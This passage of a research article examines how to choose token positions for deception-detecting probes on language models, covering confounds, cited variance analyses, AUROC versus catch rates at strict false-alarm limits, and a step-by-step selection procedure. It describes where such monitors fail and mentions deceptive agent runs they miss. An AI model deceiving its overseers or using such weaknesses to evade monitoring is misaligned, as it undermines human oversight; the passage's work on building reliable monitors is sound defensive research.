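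The two changes differ by 0.400, with a 95% interval from 0.350 to 0.448. The author later found that the code had treated some training replies as new messages when they should have continued existing ones. Fixing this reduced the difference only to 0.395.

A designer who tested only the original replies would have strongly preferred the final four tokens. Testing only the template replies would have slightly favored averaging over the full response. Neither choice of positions would make a useful monitor, since three of the four AUROCs are below 0.5 and the fourth is only slightly above it.

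It is unclear what caused the changes. The template removed the reasoning that had justified the "deceptive" label, so the new sentence may not be deceptive. The template also changed the length, wording and position of the answer, and the experiment didn't separate these effects. Removing only the tags had not meaningfully helped in the exploratory tests, so the tags alone probably don't explain the backwards rankings. The result may also be specific to Llama models, since the template had almost no effect on Gemma under full-response averaging.

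The honest and deceptive replies also mostly answered different questions. Classifying replies only by which of two question sets they came from gave an AUC of 0.946, higher than any of the probes. The author doesn't know whether the probes used this difference. The template's opposite effects also appeared within each question set, but one set contained only 21 deceptive replies and the other only 29 honest ones. The interval around the result treats the trained probes as fixed, so it doesn't reflect how much the result would change with different training examples.

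Freezing the window prevented the final model from influencing the choice. But the author used the same texts to choose the window and to test it, so a quirk of those texts could have affected both. A stronger test would use new replies as well as a new model.

### How much does position matter?

The largest comparison of design choices for deception probes might suggest that position hardly matters. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B. Like Bajwa and Poesio, they placed unfinished factual statements under an honest and a deceptive system prompt. They varied the wording of the two prompts, the set of facts, the layer, and which tokens they averaged, then measured how much of the variance in AUROC each choice explained:

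| Design choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Variance is in squared units, so the gap looks smaller when we take square roots. On Gemma, changing the prompt typically moved the AUROC about eleven times as much as changing the tokens. The gap is still large, which suggests that a designer who trains a deception probe this way should work on the prompts before adjusting the read window.

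This comparison is much weaker evidence about position in general. The five options were the first five response tokens, the first ten, all but the last five, all but the last ten, and only the chat-template tokens. In these training examples, the context determines whether a response is deceptive, so every response token can carry the difference. None of the options read only the words that state an answer or only the last token of a finished reply. For errors, where the answer matters more, Orgad and colleagues gained 0.09 on average by reading the last token of the answer instead of the last token of the reply.

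The percentages also depend on how widely each choice varied. Natarajan and colleagues wrote 57 pairs of prompts, with themes from white lies to forgery, and controls such as joking. If they had compared only similar prompts, the tokens would have explained a larger share of the variance without mattering any more. Position can also seem unimportant on average across datasets while mattering a great deal for a particular monitor, because effects in opposite directions can cancel out. In the forum experiment, reading only the final four tokens raised the AUROC by 0.356 on the original replies and lowered it by 0.043 on the template replies.

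The same study shows how much a result can change when researchers choose prompts after testing. A standard pair of prompts gave a mean AUROC of 0.689 across ten test sets, and the pair that did best on separate validation data gave 0.721. Picking the best pair for each test set after seeing the results gave 0.797.

Luck explains only part of that larger gain, because different kinds of deception do seem to favour different prompts. Natarajan and colleagues repeatedly split each test set in half and picked the best of 16 probes on one half. That probe was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance, though another probe did better in the remaining splits. A designer can choose positions in the same way and report their score on the half not used to choose them.

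### A high AUROC can favour the wrong position

Even with a fair test, AUROC may be the wrong basis for choosing positions. In AgentDecept, Zhang and colleagues' falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 7 of the 37 deceptive runs (18.9%) when they set its threshold to flag 1% of neutral turns. It caught 21 runs at 2% and all 37 at 5%. The combined detector caught 17.9%, 35.9% and 74.4% at the same three flag rates.

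These false positive rates are per turn. A run averages 16 turns, so the share of harmless runs with at least one false alarm could be higher. The sample is also small. The strictest threshold caught 7 of 37, so its true detection rate could plausibly be between 10% and 34%.

AUROC and the catch rate can rank positions differently because AUROC counts every pair of examples equally, while a strict threshold depends on the few highest-scoring harmless examples. Suppose a designer tests two positions on ten lies and 100 harmless replies. At position A, every lie scores above 97 harmless replies and below the other three. At position B, eight lies score above all the harmless replies, and the other two score above exactly half of them.

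| | AUROC | Lies caught at a 1% false positive rate | Lies caught at a 3% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position A | 0.97 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Position B | 0.90 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Choosing by AUROC selects position A, which is the better choice at a 3% false-alarm rate but useless if the limit is 1%. The designer therefore has to set the acceptable false-alarm rate before comparing positions.

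The catch rate at a strict threshold is noisier than AUROC, so choosing positions by catch rate requires more data. With 100 harmless replies, a 1% false-alarm rate means one false alarm, so a single unusual reply can determine the measured catch rate. With 1,000, it means ten false alarms, and the true false-alarm rate could still plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%.

### A procedure for choosing a read window

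The following procedure combines these lessons. It assumes that the designer has enough labelled replies to divide into three groups.

1. Decide what the monitor should detect, what kinds of text it will read and what false positive rate is acceptable. Choose the main measure now, such as the share of lies caught at a 1% false positive rate.

2. Write down a short list of read windows and pooling rules, with a reason for each. For short factual answers, the list might be the last token of the answer, the last token of the reply and the average over the reply. For context-defined lies, it might be the average over the reply and the answer to a follow-up question.

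3. Divide the data into training, selection and test sets. Keep all replies to the same question together, along with any matched versions. Otherwise a probe can do well on the test set by recognising questions it has already seen. Check whether the source, length or format of a reply predicts its label, and balance the data if it does.

4. Train a separate probe for each option on the training set, and let each option choose from the same layers. Keep the training examples and the type of probe the same, so that a difference between options comes from the tokens.

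5. Compare the options on the selection set using the main measure. If two are within the margin of error, take the simpler one. To see how well luck alone can do, shuffle the labels, repeat the whole search including the training, and record the winner's score. After a few hundred repetitions, the real winner should beat nearly all of the shuffled ones.

6. Freeze everything that affects the score. This includes the layer, the probe's weights, the pooling rule in training and in use, the treatment of punctuation and special tokens, and the fallback for replies with no answer. Set the threshold on the selection data, using harmless replies as long as those the monitor will read, because false alarms can grow with length.

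7. Run the frozen monitor once on the test set. Include replies in an unfamiliar format and, if the monitor is meant to work on several models, a model that played no part in the design. Run a text-only detector on the same replies. If the result leads to a change in the monitor, this test set has become selection data, and the new version needs a fresh one.

8. Report how many combinations the search covered and how every option scored, including the losers. For the winner, give the selection and test scores side by side, since a large drop suggests a lucky choice. Give the AUROC, the share of lies or errors caught and the actual false positive rate on the test set, each with an interval. State exactly which tokens the monitor read, preferably with an example reply that marks them.
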